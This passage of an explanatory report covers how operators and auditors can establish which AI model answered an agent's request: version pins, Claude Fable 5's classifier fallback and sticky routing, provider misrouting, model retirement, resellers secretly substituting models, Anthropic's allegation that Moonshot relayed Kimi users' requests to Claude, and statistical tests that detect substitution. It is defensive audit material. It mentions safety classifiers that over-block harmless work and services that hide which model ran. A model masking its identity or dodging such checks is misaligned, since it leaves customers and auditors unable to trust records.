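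Some models let operators control settings for choosing tokens, such as temperature, which sets how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so operators cannot pin one. It also doesn't return token probabilities, so auditors have less evidence of how close a decision was.

Safety filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. A provider can change a filter without changing the model. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that it is building "account trust signals", among other factors, into the filters for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. An auditor who repeats the wholesaler's request from another account could therefore get a different result, even from the same model on the same day.

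The parts of the agent that the operator controls can change just as easily. An engineer can edit the system instructions or, less obviously, a tool's description. The model reads that description before deciding whether to call the tool, so changing "approve a payment" to "approve a payment after the clerk has checked it" may change the agent's decisions. A tool can also change while its description stays the same, for example if `look_up_supplier` starts to query a different database.

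An agent's configuration may change during a session. In OpenAI's Agents API, OpenAI runs the harness for customers. Since 30 October 2026, customers have been able to replace an agent's tools mid-session, and some of the new tools take effect at the next model call. A hash of the tool list from the start of the session would then be wrong for the rest of it.

Memory changes the most, because many agents write notes in one session and read them in the next. An agent that has noted "this supplier changes banks often" may approve an invoice that it would have put on hold a week earlier. Harnesses also replace older messages in long conversations with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary omits the rule about bank details or the result of a look-up, the model makes its next decision without it. On 30 October, OpenAI made its Agents API run compaction in the background by default.

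### A full pin for the invoice agent

A full pin has to cover all these parts, or at least those the operator can observe. The wholesaler could write the pin as a single file and put the file's hash in the "config" field of each record. The values below are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```
FIXED BEFORE THE RUN
  agent             invoice-agent/3.2
  model             M-2026-05 (snapshot)
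  platform          provider's own API, interface version 2026-05-01
  fallback models   none
  settings          temperature 0, at most 2,000 output tokens
  instructions      sha256:1f0c...
  tool definitions  sha256:88da...
  tool servers      payments 4.1.7, supplier-db 2.9.0
  harness           program image sha256:c27b...
  memory            sha256:e3a9...

SAVED FROM EVERY MODEL CALL
  prompt            the full text, after any compaction
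  model requested   from the harness
  model answering   from the provider's response
  attempts          every model the provider tried
  stop reason       finished, refused or cut off
  response ID       from the provider
  time              start and end of the call
```

The file has two parts because some facts don't exist until the agent runs. Memory belongs in both parts. The hash identifies the notes as they were when the run began, and the saved prompts show which of them the model received. The wholesaler must also keep the files behind the hashes, since nobody can recover the instructions from a hash like `1f0c...`.

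The "config" value in the 9 June record, `7be1...c4`, covers only the file that the wholesaler chose to hash. If that file held only the instructions, an engineer could have changed a tool description or a note in memory without affecting the value. If it was a full pin, the auditor can check each part separately. Either way, the hash is a declaration by the harness.

The wholesaler can't measure the provider's router, numerical precision or safety filters, so the file has no entry for them. The wholesaler can record only the time and the response ID. An auditor can compare the time with the provider's published list of changes, and the provider can use the ID to find the call in its logs, if it still has them.

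### Fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8

The line "fallback models: none" in the pin matters because a pinned model can decline a request that another model then answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with this kind of fallback on 9 June 2026. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide published the same day, explains that safety classifiers check every request. They block offensive cybersecurity work, much of biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic deliberately made them conservative, so they sometimes block harmless technical work too.

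Suppose the wholesaler's agent ran on Fable 5 and received an invoice from a laboratory supplier for virus cultures and growth media. If the harness had fallback switched on, the call would go as follows:

1. The harness sends the prompt, names `claude-fable-5` as the model and lists `claude-opus-4-8` under `fallbacks`.
2. A classifier flags the biological content and blocks Fable 5's answer.
3. Anthropic's API runs the same request on Claude Opus 4.8.
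4. The harness receives one response, with the ordinary status code for success.

The guide's sample response contains these values:

| Part of the exchange | Value |
|---|---|
| `model` in the request | `claude-fable-5` |
| `model` in the response | `claude-opus-4-8` |
| First block of the content | type `fallback`, from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 |
| First entry in `usage.iterations` | type `message`, Fable 5, 408 tokens in, 0 out |
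| Second entry in `usage.iterations` | type `fallback_message`, Opus 4.8, 412 tokens in, 264 out |

Fable 5 produced no output, so all 264 tokens came from Opus 4.8. A harness that logged only the requested model would attribute them to Fable 5.

The next call is easier to get wrong. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send later requests straight to Opus 4.8, a practice that Anthropic calls sticky routing. It avoids paying for an attempt that the classifiers would probably block again. No switch takes place during such a call, so the content has no `fallback` block. For the laboratory invoice, three successive calls could look like this:

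| What the model decides | Requested | Answered | `fallback` block in the content | `fallback_message` in `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | no | no |
| Look up the supplier | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | yes | yes |
| Approve the payment | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | no | yes |

An auditor who searched the log for `fallback` blocks would find the look-up but wrongly attribute the disputed approval to Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues therefore call `usage.iterations` the reliable field. It lists the attempts the API made for each call, including calls that went directly to the fallback model.

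The response's `model` field is also correct in all three calls, provided the harness reads it at the right moment. Many harnesses stream responses, receiving the text as the model writes it. If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 halfway through a streamed answer, the opening message has already named Fable 5. The API keeps the partial text, marks the switch, and has Opus 4.8 continue it. Two models have then written parts of the finished answer, so a record with a single model field can't describe it correctly.

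When an agent delegates work to other agents, the log needs a separate model entry for each agent. When a classifier blocks one agent's request, only that agent moves to Opus 4.8, and the others in the session stay on Fable 5. If the invoice agent gave the laboratory invoice to a helper, the helper's summary could come from Opus 4.8 and the approval from Fable 5. A log with one model name per session would then list the wrong model for either the summary or the approval.

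API customers get fallback only on requests that include the `fallbacks` setting. Without it, a blocked call returns a refusal and no second model runs. Bricken and colleagues warn that the code behind retry buttons and follow-up calls after a tool has run often builds its own requests, which can omit the setting without anyone noticing. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own apps switch models by default, display a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The default also applies in Claude Code, so a company can have fallback on in its programmers' tools and off in its payment system.

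The apps' classifiers check the user's message as well as files, search results, memory and material from connected services. Someone who sends a document to an agent can therefore influence which model reads it, perhaps without intending to.

### Fallback on current models

When Fable 5 was new, it had only one permitted fallback. The UK AI Security Institute gives the same limit in the documentation for Inspect, its model-testing software. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* had described Fable 5's second successor, and the fallback rules had become more complicated. With Fable 5.2, most of Anthropic's apps send requests flagged by the cybersecurity filter to Opus 4.8 and those flagged by the biology filter to Opus 5. API customers still have to set up fallback themselves.

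Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now covers several more models that can refuse in this way, including Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. It also describes a `"default"` setting, which lets Anthropic choose the fallback model based on the reason for the refusal. Anthropic does not publish this routing for each model and can change it as its recommendations change. An operator who writes "fallback: default" in a pin therefore leaves part of the choice of model to Anthropic. The operator can instead keep that choice by listing up to three models by name in their own configuration.

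Some details are now more useful to an auditor than they were in the June version. The `fallback` block now includes a `trigger` field with the reason for the refusal, and the documentation specifies that sticky routing lasts about an hour. Anthropic describes this routing as best-effort, so Fable 5 may get another attempt at any time, and one long conversation can alternate between models. A `fallback_message` entry isn't quite enough by itself, because it also appears when the last fallback model refuses, so the documentation's sample code also checks the stop reason.

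The streaming rules have changed since June. According to the June guide, if a classifier blocked a request before any output, the stream began with the fallback model's answer and contained no marker. The current documentation puts a `fallback` block first in that case. An auditor who applied November's rules to a stream recorded in June could take the missing block as evidence that Fable 5 had answered. An operator should therefore save a copy of the provider's documentation with each pin, as it should with an agent's published card.

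How fallback works also depends on the platform. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, did not support automatic fallback when Fable 5 launched, so the customer's software had to send a second request. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as valid fallback models on Bedrock. When the customer's software makes the switch, the evidence is in two calls, and an auditor needs both to see that the first ended in a refusal.

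### Redirects, misrouting and suspensions

Fallback is a documented feature that customers choose. Providers have also changed what customers get under a model name without their customers requesting it. None of the cases here involved a provider trying to pass one model off as another, which is a separate problem with its own evidence.

In May 2025, developers who requested `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` from Google's Gemini API started to receive answers from a newer model. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, contains their complaints. One developer posted the details of a response to a request for the March model, in which the `model_version` field read `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`. Only a harness that saved this field had an accurate record of which model had answered.

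The thread's participants disagreed about whether Google had broken a promise. Critics argued that a date in a model's name signals a fixed snapshot, as it did at other providers. Others replied that Google had marked the model as a preview and reserved the right to change it. Both points are reasonable, but an auditor needs to know which model ran even if the provider was entitled to change it. According to one participant, the maintainers of Aider, a coding tool with a public benchmark, had found a mistake in the cost they had published for the March model but couldn't correct it because the name no longer led to that model.

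Later in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a participant reported that the March name still worked on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users there had fixed the random seed, set the temperature to 0 and compared the text, token probabilities and token counts for the March and May names. The results differed, while two names for the March model gave identical results. The post summarises these tests without including the outputs, so the evidence is fairly weak. If it is right, one dated name referred to different models on two Google services at the same time, which is why the wholesaler's pin has a line for the platform. Google later also redirected the May name to `gemini-2.5-pro`, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*.

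Anthropic's case from 2025 is harder to spot in a log because the model name in the response stayed the same. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

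An agent makes many calls per task, so even a low error rate can affect a lot of tasks. If each call has an independent chance *p* of going to the wrong server, the chance that a task of *n* calls includes at least one such call is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task of 20 calls, that is about 15% when *p* is 0.8% and about 97% when *p* is 16%. But the calls weren't independent. Anthropic says its routing was sticky here too, so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. The error therefore affected fewer tasks than the formula suggests, but a larger part of each affected task.

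Two other faults overlapped with the misrouting. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and the other made the software choose tokens incorrectly. Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the problems users were reporting. The last fix for the routing error reached Amazon Bedrock on 18 September, more than six weeks after the error began. Any log from those weeks would have the right model name on the affected answers, so detecting such changes takes repeated tests of the service's outputs.

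Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 for a time. Its product page lists a notice after the launch that access was unavailable and a later notice that Anthropic had restored it, but neither summary gives a cause. A withdrawal doesn't falsify any record by itself, but it forces the operator to stop the agent or run it on another model. Anthropic's fallback responds only to a safety refusal, so the customer receives an error if there is an overload or a server error. If the wholesaler's harness then switches to another company's model under its own emergency rule, only the wholesaler's log records the whole switch.

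### After a version is retired

Even a complete pin becomes harder to use once the provider withdraws the model. An auditor who doubts that M-2026-05 approved the invoice can send that model the recorded prompt a few hundred times and count the approvals, but only while the provider still serves it, because customers of a closed model never receive its weights.

OpenAI promises in *Deprecations* to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December, sixteen months after the date in the model's name. Ordinary customers can't send requests to the model after it shuts down. OpenAI says some customers may be able to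 keep access for longer by buying dedicated capacity. That could help a large company in a lawsuit, but probably not a small supplier who disputes one payment.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's earliest retirement date as 9 June 2027, a year after its release. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes retired models as permanently deactivated, and a request for one typically produces an error. An error is clearer than a redirect to a newer model, which may lead an auditor to run hundreds of tests and draw a confident conclusion about the wrong model.

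An outside auditor may lose access to a model before the operator does. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer reported that a new Google Cloud project got an error that Google had closed the model to new users, although Google's documentation still listed it as available until 16 October 2026. If the wholesaler still had access under such a rule, the supplier's auditor might have to run the tests through the wholesaler's account, which would give the party under suspicion some control over the evidence.

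A provider can retire stored instructions as well as models. OpenAI has let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but plans to shut that feature down on 30 November 2026. An operator whose records contain only a reference to a stored prompt needs to copy the text before then so that an auditor can still read the instructions.

The wholesaler can preserve some evidence while the model is still available. It could ask an independent firm to send M-2026-05 a fixed set of invoices, save every response and have the collection timestamped. An auditor could later compare the disputed output with the saved responses, but could not run new prompts once the model is retired. If a dispute is already open, the firm should run the recorded prompt from that dispute before the retirement date, although the service may have changed since 9 June.

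## Services that ran a different model from the one named

A version pin doesn't protect the wholesaler against substitution, because a service that secretly runs another model can still return the pinned name.

### Forms of substitution and their motives

A service that charges for a large model can save money by running a smaller one, which needs less computation per token. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a reseller that charged $0.65 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini, when OpenAI charged $0.60. At those prices, a reseller would keep 5 cents per million tokens if it paid OpenAI's list price, but 55 cents if it ran a small open model, whose weights anyone can download, at a cost of perhaps 10 cents.

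A service can also save money by running a quantised copy of the named model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte chip instead of two. The copy behaves mostly like the original, so this substitution is hard to detect.

A service may keep running an older version because it has already paid for the setup, or because nobody has updated the request routing. The service may not be trying to deceive anyone, but its customers' records are still wrong.

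Another company's model may be cheaper or better than the one named. A company with a weaker model could use a rival's to give its customers better answers, then save those answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

In every case the provider knows which model it runs, while the customer sees only a name and a price. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which used-car sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. When buyers can't tell the difference, a seller who pays for the real product can lose business to one who doesn't.

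### The shadow-API study

Zhang and colleagues looked for model substitution among "shadow APIs", their term for unofficial resellers that sell access to well-known models through their own accounts and don't publish where they send customers' requests. Some of the demand comes from countries where the official services are unavailable, such as China, Russia and Iran.

The researchers started with 2,113 papers from two AI conferences in 2024 whose authors had released their code. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses and found more, bringing the totals to 17 resellers and 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services later closed, so a customer in a dispute might have nobody to ask for logs.

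Zhang and colleagues then tested three resellers, which they call A, E and H. They chose resellers that were popular, open to the public and offered models from all three developers in the study, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They bought access to the same eight models from each reseller, which gave them 24 endpoints. Between September and December 2025, they compared each endpoint's answers to a fixed set of questions with the fingerprints of 60 models.

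Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers were closest to a different model from the one sold. Another three (12.5%) were closest to the right model but more than 1.25 times as far from its fingerprint as the official service was. The other ten passed.

| Reseller | Model sold | Closest match | Price relative to the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1.00 |
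| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 1.00 |
| A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.10 to 7.25 |
| A | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older version | about 0.6 |
| A | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | about 0.6 |
| E | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 0.71 |
| E | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 0.7 |
| H | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.09 |
| H | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1.09 |
| H | DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 |
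| H | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.80 |

Saving money explains only some of these rows. In four of them, the closest match is a larger or newer model than the one sold. Reseller H's GPT-5-mini most closely matched GPT-5, which cost five times as much at official prices, so the reseller had no obvious reason to make that swap. Zhang and colleagues describe reseller A's Gemini 2.0 Flash as a cheaper model sold at a premium, but their price list shows that the closest match, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost more. These four rows may reflect careless routing, or a test that confuses closely related models.

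The mismatch in the two DeepSeek-Reasoner rows could have an even simpler cause, a single wrong setting. Reseller A sold DeepSeek-Reasoner as the "thinking" form of DeepSeek-V3.2, which works through a problem before answering, and DeepSeek-Chat as the ordinary form, which doesn't.

Price was a poor guide to a reseller's honesty. Reseller E charged about 30% less than the official price for every GPT and Gemini model and had two failures in eight. Reseller H charged 9% more for the same models and had four. A statistical analysis of all 24 endpoints also found no link between price and loss of accuracy, although 24 is too few to rule one out. A reseller could afford to sell the real model at a discount if it used stolen API keys or saved customers' conversations and sold them to AI companies, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers of both kinds.

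The most informative case is the GPT-4o-mini that reseller H appeared to replace with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B separately to see how its abilities compared with those of the official GPT-4o-mini:

| Test | Official GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 14.44% | 3.33% |
| GPQA, doctoral-level science questions | 44.61% | 42.93% |

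AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the first row means that GPT-4o-mini solved an average of just over four and Qwen2.5-7B solved one. The two models scored almost the same on GPQA, so a customer who checked the service with science questions would probably not have noticed the difference. The Qwen2.5-7B scores come from the model itself, not from reseller H, but the reseller's accuracy on AIME also fell sharply.

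### What a failed fingerprint proves

Failing the fingerprint test is evidence that, during the test, the service's outputs resembled another model's more than those of the model it claimed to run. Zhang and colleagues also ran a second test, which checks whether two sets of outputs are likely to come from the same distribution, and the two tests agreed on most endpoints. The second test found a difference from the official service on both AIME and GPQA for nine of the eleven endpoints that had failed the fingerprint test, but for only one of the other thirteen.

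The evidence about which model replaced the original is weaker. The fingerprint test picks the closest of 60 models, even if the real one isn't on the list. It matched the GPT-5 endpoints at resellers A and E most closely to GLM-4-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights. Yet their accuracy on AIME was only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, and a model that small is unlikely to come so close to GPT-5 in competition mathematics. The endpoints were also far from GLM-4-9B's fingerprint, at distances of 20.88 and 23.50, compared with 13.14 between the official GPT-5 and its own fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform comparably on standard tests. It seems at least as likely that the resellers ran a stronger model missing from the list, or GPT-5 with extra instructions that changed its style.

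The researchers measured the test's error rates on six services they had set up themselves, three that ran the model they named and three that didn't. The test wrongly failed the honest services 3% of the time and missed substitution 5% of the time. With a 3% error rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance errors can't explain eleven failures. But the researchers had already seen the kinds of substitution they tested, and the test may do worse on others.

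How much a single failure proves depends on how common substitution is. If 10 of 1,000 services from reputable providers secretly ran another model, the test would catch nine or ten of them but would also fail about 30 of the 990 that ran the named model. Only about one failure in four would reflect a real substitution. If half of the services secretly ran another model, about 97% of failures would reflect one. The wholesaler should therefore take a failure more seriously if it bought access from an anonymous reseller than if it bought it from the model's developer, and repeat the test in either case.

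A failed test also doesn't show who switched the model. Reseller E buys from more than 54 suppliers and labels some of its offers as "reverse-engineered" or "capability-degraded". Zhang and colleagues tested only the eight offers it labelled as official, and two failed. Reseller E may have lied about them, or one of its suppliers may have lied to reseller E. The researchers call such a mismatch a "deceptive model claim", but say the term doesn't establish intent.

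A service can pass the identity test and still perform much worse than the official one. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash most closely matched the right model, but their accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. The three resellers' answers agreed with Google's almost equally often, between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier. A record that named Gemini 2.5 Flash could therefore have been correct about the model but misleading about how well it performed.

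### Anthropic's allegation against Moonshot

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of answering some Kimi users with Claude. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Claude's Opus models, and showed Claude's answers to the customers. It says the requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic doesn't allow access from China. Spread evenly, the traffic would be fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look much like ordinary use.

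Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, a Taiwanese news article, distinguishes this training from relaying requests to Claude. A model trained on Claude's outputs still produces its own answers, so only relaying makes the model name in a customer's record false. For example, Anthropic says Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude to create training data, but reports finding no sign that Xiaomi gave Claude's answers to those users.

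Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* reports that Moonshot routed more than 23 million exchanges to Claude, but Anthropic gives that number as the total scale of Moonshot's "distillation attacks" between May and July, not the number of customer requests Claude answered. Anthropic doesn't say what share of Kimi's traffic Moonshot relayed to Claude, so an auditor can't estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote any particular Kimi answer.

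Anthropic, which made the allegation, had unusually good evidence because it could see the requests as they arrived, including private code and surveillance data that users seem to have meant for Kimi. It also had a strong interest in the outcome, since it competes with Moonshot and was preparing to go public at the time. Its published description of the traffic doesn't explain how it traced the accounts to Moonshot. Anthropic also says that users thought they were using Kimi, but admits that it doesn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding.

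Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The ministry said this before Anthropic's report, so it was not responding to the claim about Kimi's users.

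China's internet regulator later began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the claim, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reported that it sent officials to interview executives and staff at the companies' offices. The regulator's main concern was reportedly whether military, police and corporate data had reached the United States. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that this may explain why Alibaba is not the focus. Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to Alibaba but doesn't accuse it of relaying customers' requests. These September reports don't include the investigation's findings, so they don't confirm that Claude answered Kimi's users.

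In a similar allegation, Anthropic says DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified certain coding harnesses, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and relayed some of those users' requests to Claude. If this is true, an auditor who tested DeepSeek with a simple script would have reached DeepSeek's own model, while a programmer using OpenCode might have received answers from Claude. An auditor testing the service that the invoice agent used would therefore need to send requests that look like the agent's, preferably from the same account.

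### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

A company can also put its own name on a model that it built from someone else's. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and launched it without disclosing the base. Unlike in the alleged relaying of Kimi requests, the name in a customer's log is still accurate, because someone who selects Composer 2 gets Composer 2. But the log doesn't show where the model came from.

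The missing information can still matter to an auditor. A weakness that researchers find in Kimi K2.5 may also be present in Composer 2, but a company that searched its logs for "Kimi" wouldn't learn that it was affected. Because the two models share an origin, a fingerprint test that had a reference for Kimi K2.5 but none for Composer 2 might also match Composer 2 to Kimi, making it look as if an honest service had substituted one model for another. The auditor needs to know a model's base before treating such a match as suspicious.

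### Why asking a model its name settles nothing

The easiest check is to ask the service which model it is. *The Identity Crisis*, a China-US Focus commentary from March 2026, describes a user who typed a question into Moonshot's Kimi and received the reply "Hi, I'm Claude". This anecdote does not prove that Moonshot was relaying requests, even after Anthropic's allegation, because the full prompt and settings are missing and the reply has at least two other explanations.

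Training data is one reason a model may give the wrong name. A language model can't inspect its own weights to find out what it is, so it produces a name the same way it produces any other text. If its training data contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude, "Claude" becomes a likely answer when it is asked its name. Those conversations may come from public web pages or from deliberate distillation. Developers usually train a model to give its correct name, but the training may not work for every language or every wording of the question.

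The other explanation is that the harness's instructions include the name Claude. Moonshot's API for Kimi works with software written for Claude, so a customer can keep using a Claude harness and change only the address it sends requests to. If the harness's instructions begin with "You are Claude", Kimi will probably identify itself as Claude.

A service can hide a substitution just as easily with instructions. If it secretly ran Claude, it could add "You are Kimi" to every request, and Claude would probably give that name when asked what model it was. The table shows the most likely answers in four invented cases.

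| Model that ran | Instructions about its name | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi, trained on many of Claude's conversations | none | Kimi or Claude |
| Kimi, used through a tool written for Claude | "You are Claude" | Claude |
| Claude, behind a service sold as Kimi | none | Claude |
| Claude, behind a service sold as Kimi | "You are Kimi" | Kimi |

The answer "Claude" is consistent with three of the four cases, and only one of those is a substitution. An honest service could answer "Kimi", but so could a carefully fraudulent one. A correct name is almost no evidence that the right model ran, because anyone trying to deceive customers would make sure the service gave that name.

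A wrong name is slightly more useful. If the service behind the invoice agent answered with a name other than M-2026-05, the wholesaler should first read the full prompt that its harness sent, since the harness may have supplied the name. If the prompt contains no name, the wholesaler has good reason to test the service properly, though M-2026-05 itself could have given the same wrong name because of its training data.

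## Testing a model service by its outputs

An auditor who suspects that a service is running a different model from the one it claims can collect many answers from the service and compare them with answers from a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the claimed model. The comparison needs no help from the service and doesn't rely on the model name in the service's responses.

### The question in mathematical form

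With P(y | x) again as the probability of an output *y* after a prompt *x*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, define an honest service as one whose outputs have the same probabilities as the claimed model's:

P_service(y | x) = P_claimed(y | x), for every prompt x in the auditor's range

The auditor sees only samples of the model's outputs, not their probabilities, and two samples from the same model nearly always differ a little. A statistical test measures the difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce one at least as large. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the auditor usually rejects the claim that the service is honest. With this threshold, about 5% of honest services will fail by chance, and this share is the test's false alarm rate. The test's power is the share of real substitutions it catches.

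Suppose an auditor asks for a number from 1 to 10. The reference model answers "7" in 120 of 200 attempts (60%) and the service does so in 90 of 200 (45%). Over both samples, the share of sevens is 52.5%, so the gap in standard errors is:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.0

Two samples from the same model would differ this much only about once in 370 comparisons. If the true rates are 60% and 45%, a test of this size would detect the difference about 85% of the time.

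If the service sends only a tenth of its requests to the other model, it will answer "7" about 58.5% of the time. The gap then falls from 15 percentage points to 1.5, and z falls to about 0.3. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many samples, or 20,000 from each side, to bring z back to 3.0.

In general, if a fraction *q* of the traffic goes to the other model, the auditor needs about 1/q² times as many samples as if all of it did. Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first. If each misrouted answer had changed as much as in this example, an auditor would have needed about three million samples from each side to detect the error. When the error peaked at 16% of requests, about 7,800 from each side would have been enough.

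### Model equality testing

A single question is a weak test because two models may happen to answer it alike. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test that compares whole passages of text over many prompts. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a measure of similarity, *k*, between two outputs:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

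Here *y* and *y′* are two outputs from the reference model for a prompt, *z* and *z′* are two outputs from the service for the same prompt, and E is the average. If the service runs the reference model, its outputs resemble the reference outputs as much as the reference outputs resemble each other, and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two outputs have the same token.

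For the number question, we can treat every answer other than "7" as the same answer. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two service answers match with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.49. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.045. If only a tenth of the traffic is substituted, the MMD is 0.00045.

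To test whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can pool the two sets of outputs, split them at random into two new sets and calculate the MMD again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the MMD tends to be when there is no real difference.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, using 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage and an average of ten answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised copies and watermarked copies, which favour certain words so that their owner can recognise the text. It also detected brief extra training of a Llama model more than half the time, even when the training used only computer code and the test used only Wikipedia.

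Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap except some between Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers then audited 31 endpoints, each serving one Llama model at one company. They accepted two versions of each model, full precision and 16-bit, and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both. Each test cost a dollar or less. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock.

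Some of the differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. They also varied less than those of Meta's model. When the researchers asked for the rest of a reference to a book on horror films, the three Perplexity answers they print all name the same publisher and year. Of the three from Meta's model, two name different publishers and years, and the third names neither. A changed sampling setting could explain this, so failing the test doesn't show that Perplexity ran another model.

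Passing the test doesn't prove that the weights were unchanged. Together AI disclosed that it used quantisation, yet it passed every test. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded that company. The paper declares this and adds that no company in the audit learned of the work before publication.

### A test with one answer per prompt

Asking the same question ten times costs money and looks unlike ordinary use. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, moved the repetition to the auditor's own machine:

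1. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary prompts and saves one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs the reference model 100 times on each prompt.
3. A program scores every answer by how unexpected it is under the reference model. For each token, it finds the token's position in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, with the most probable first, and takes the logarithm. The score is the average. An answer whose three tokens were in positions 1, 1 and 4 would score (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3 ≈ 0.46.
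4. The program ranks the service's answer among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 93 of them, its rank is 0.93.
5. The auditor checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the reference model, its answer is one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the 100 ranks should fall in each tenth of the range. A cruder copy will probably choose unlikely tokens more often, which pushes its ranks towards 1. With the ranks sorted from smallest (r₁) to largest (rₙ), the test measures unevenness as:

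ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Perfectly even ranks make every term in the sum zero. The larger ω² is, the less likely it is that the service runs the reference model.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with model equality testing, giving each 100 calls to the service. They varied the share of traffic sent to a substitute model from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

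| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
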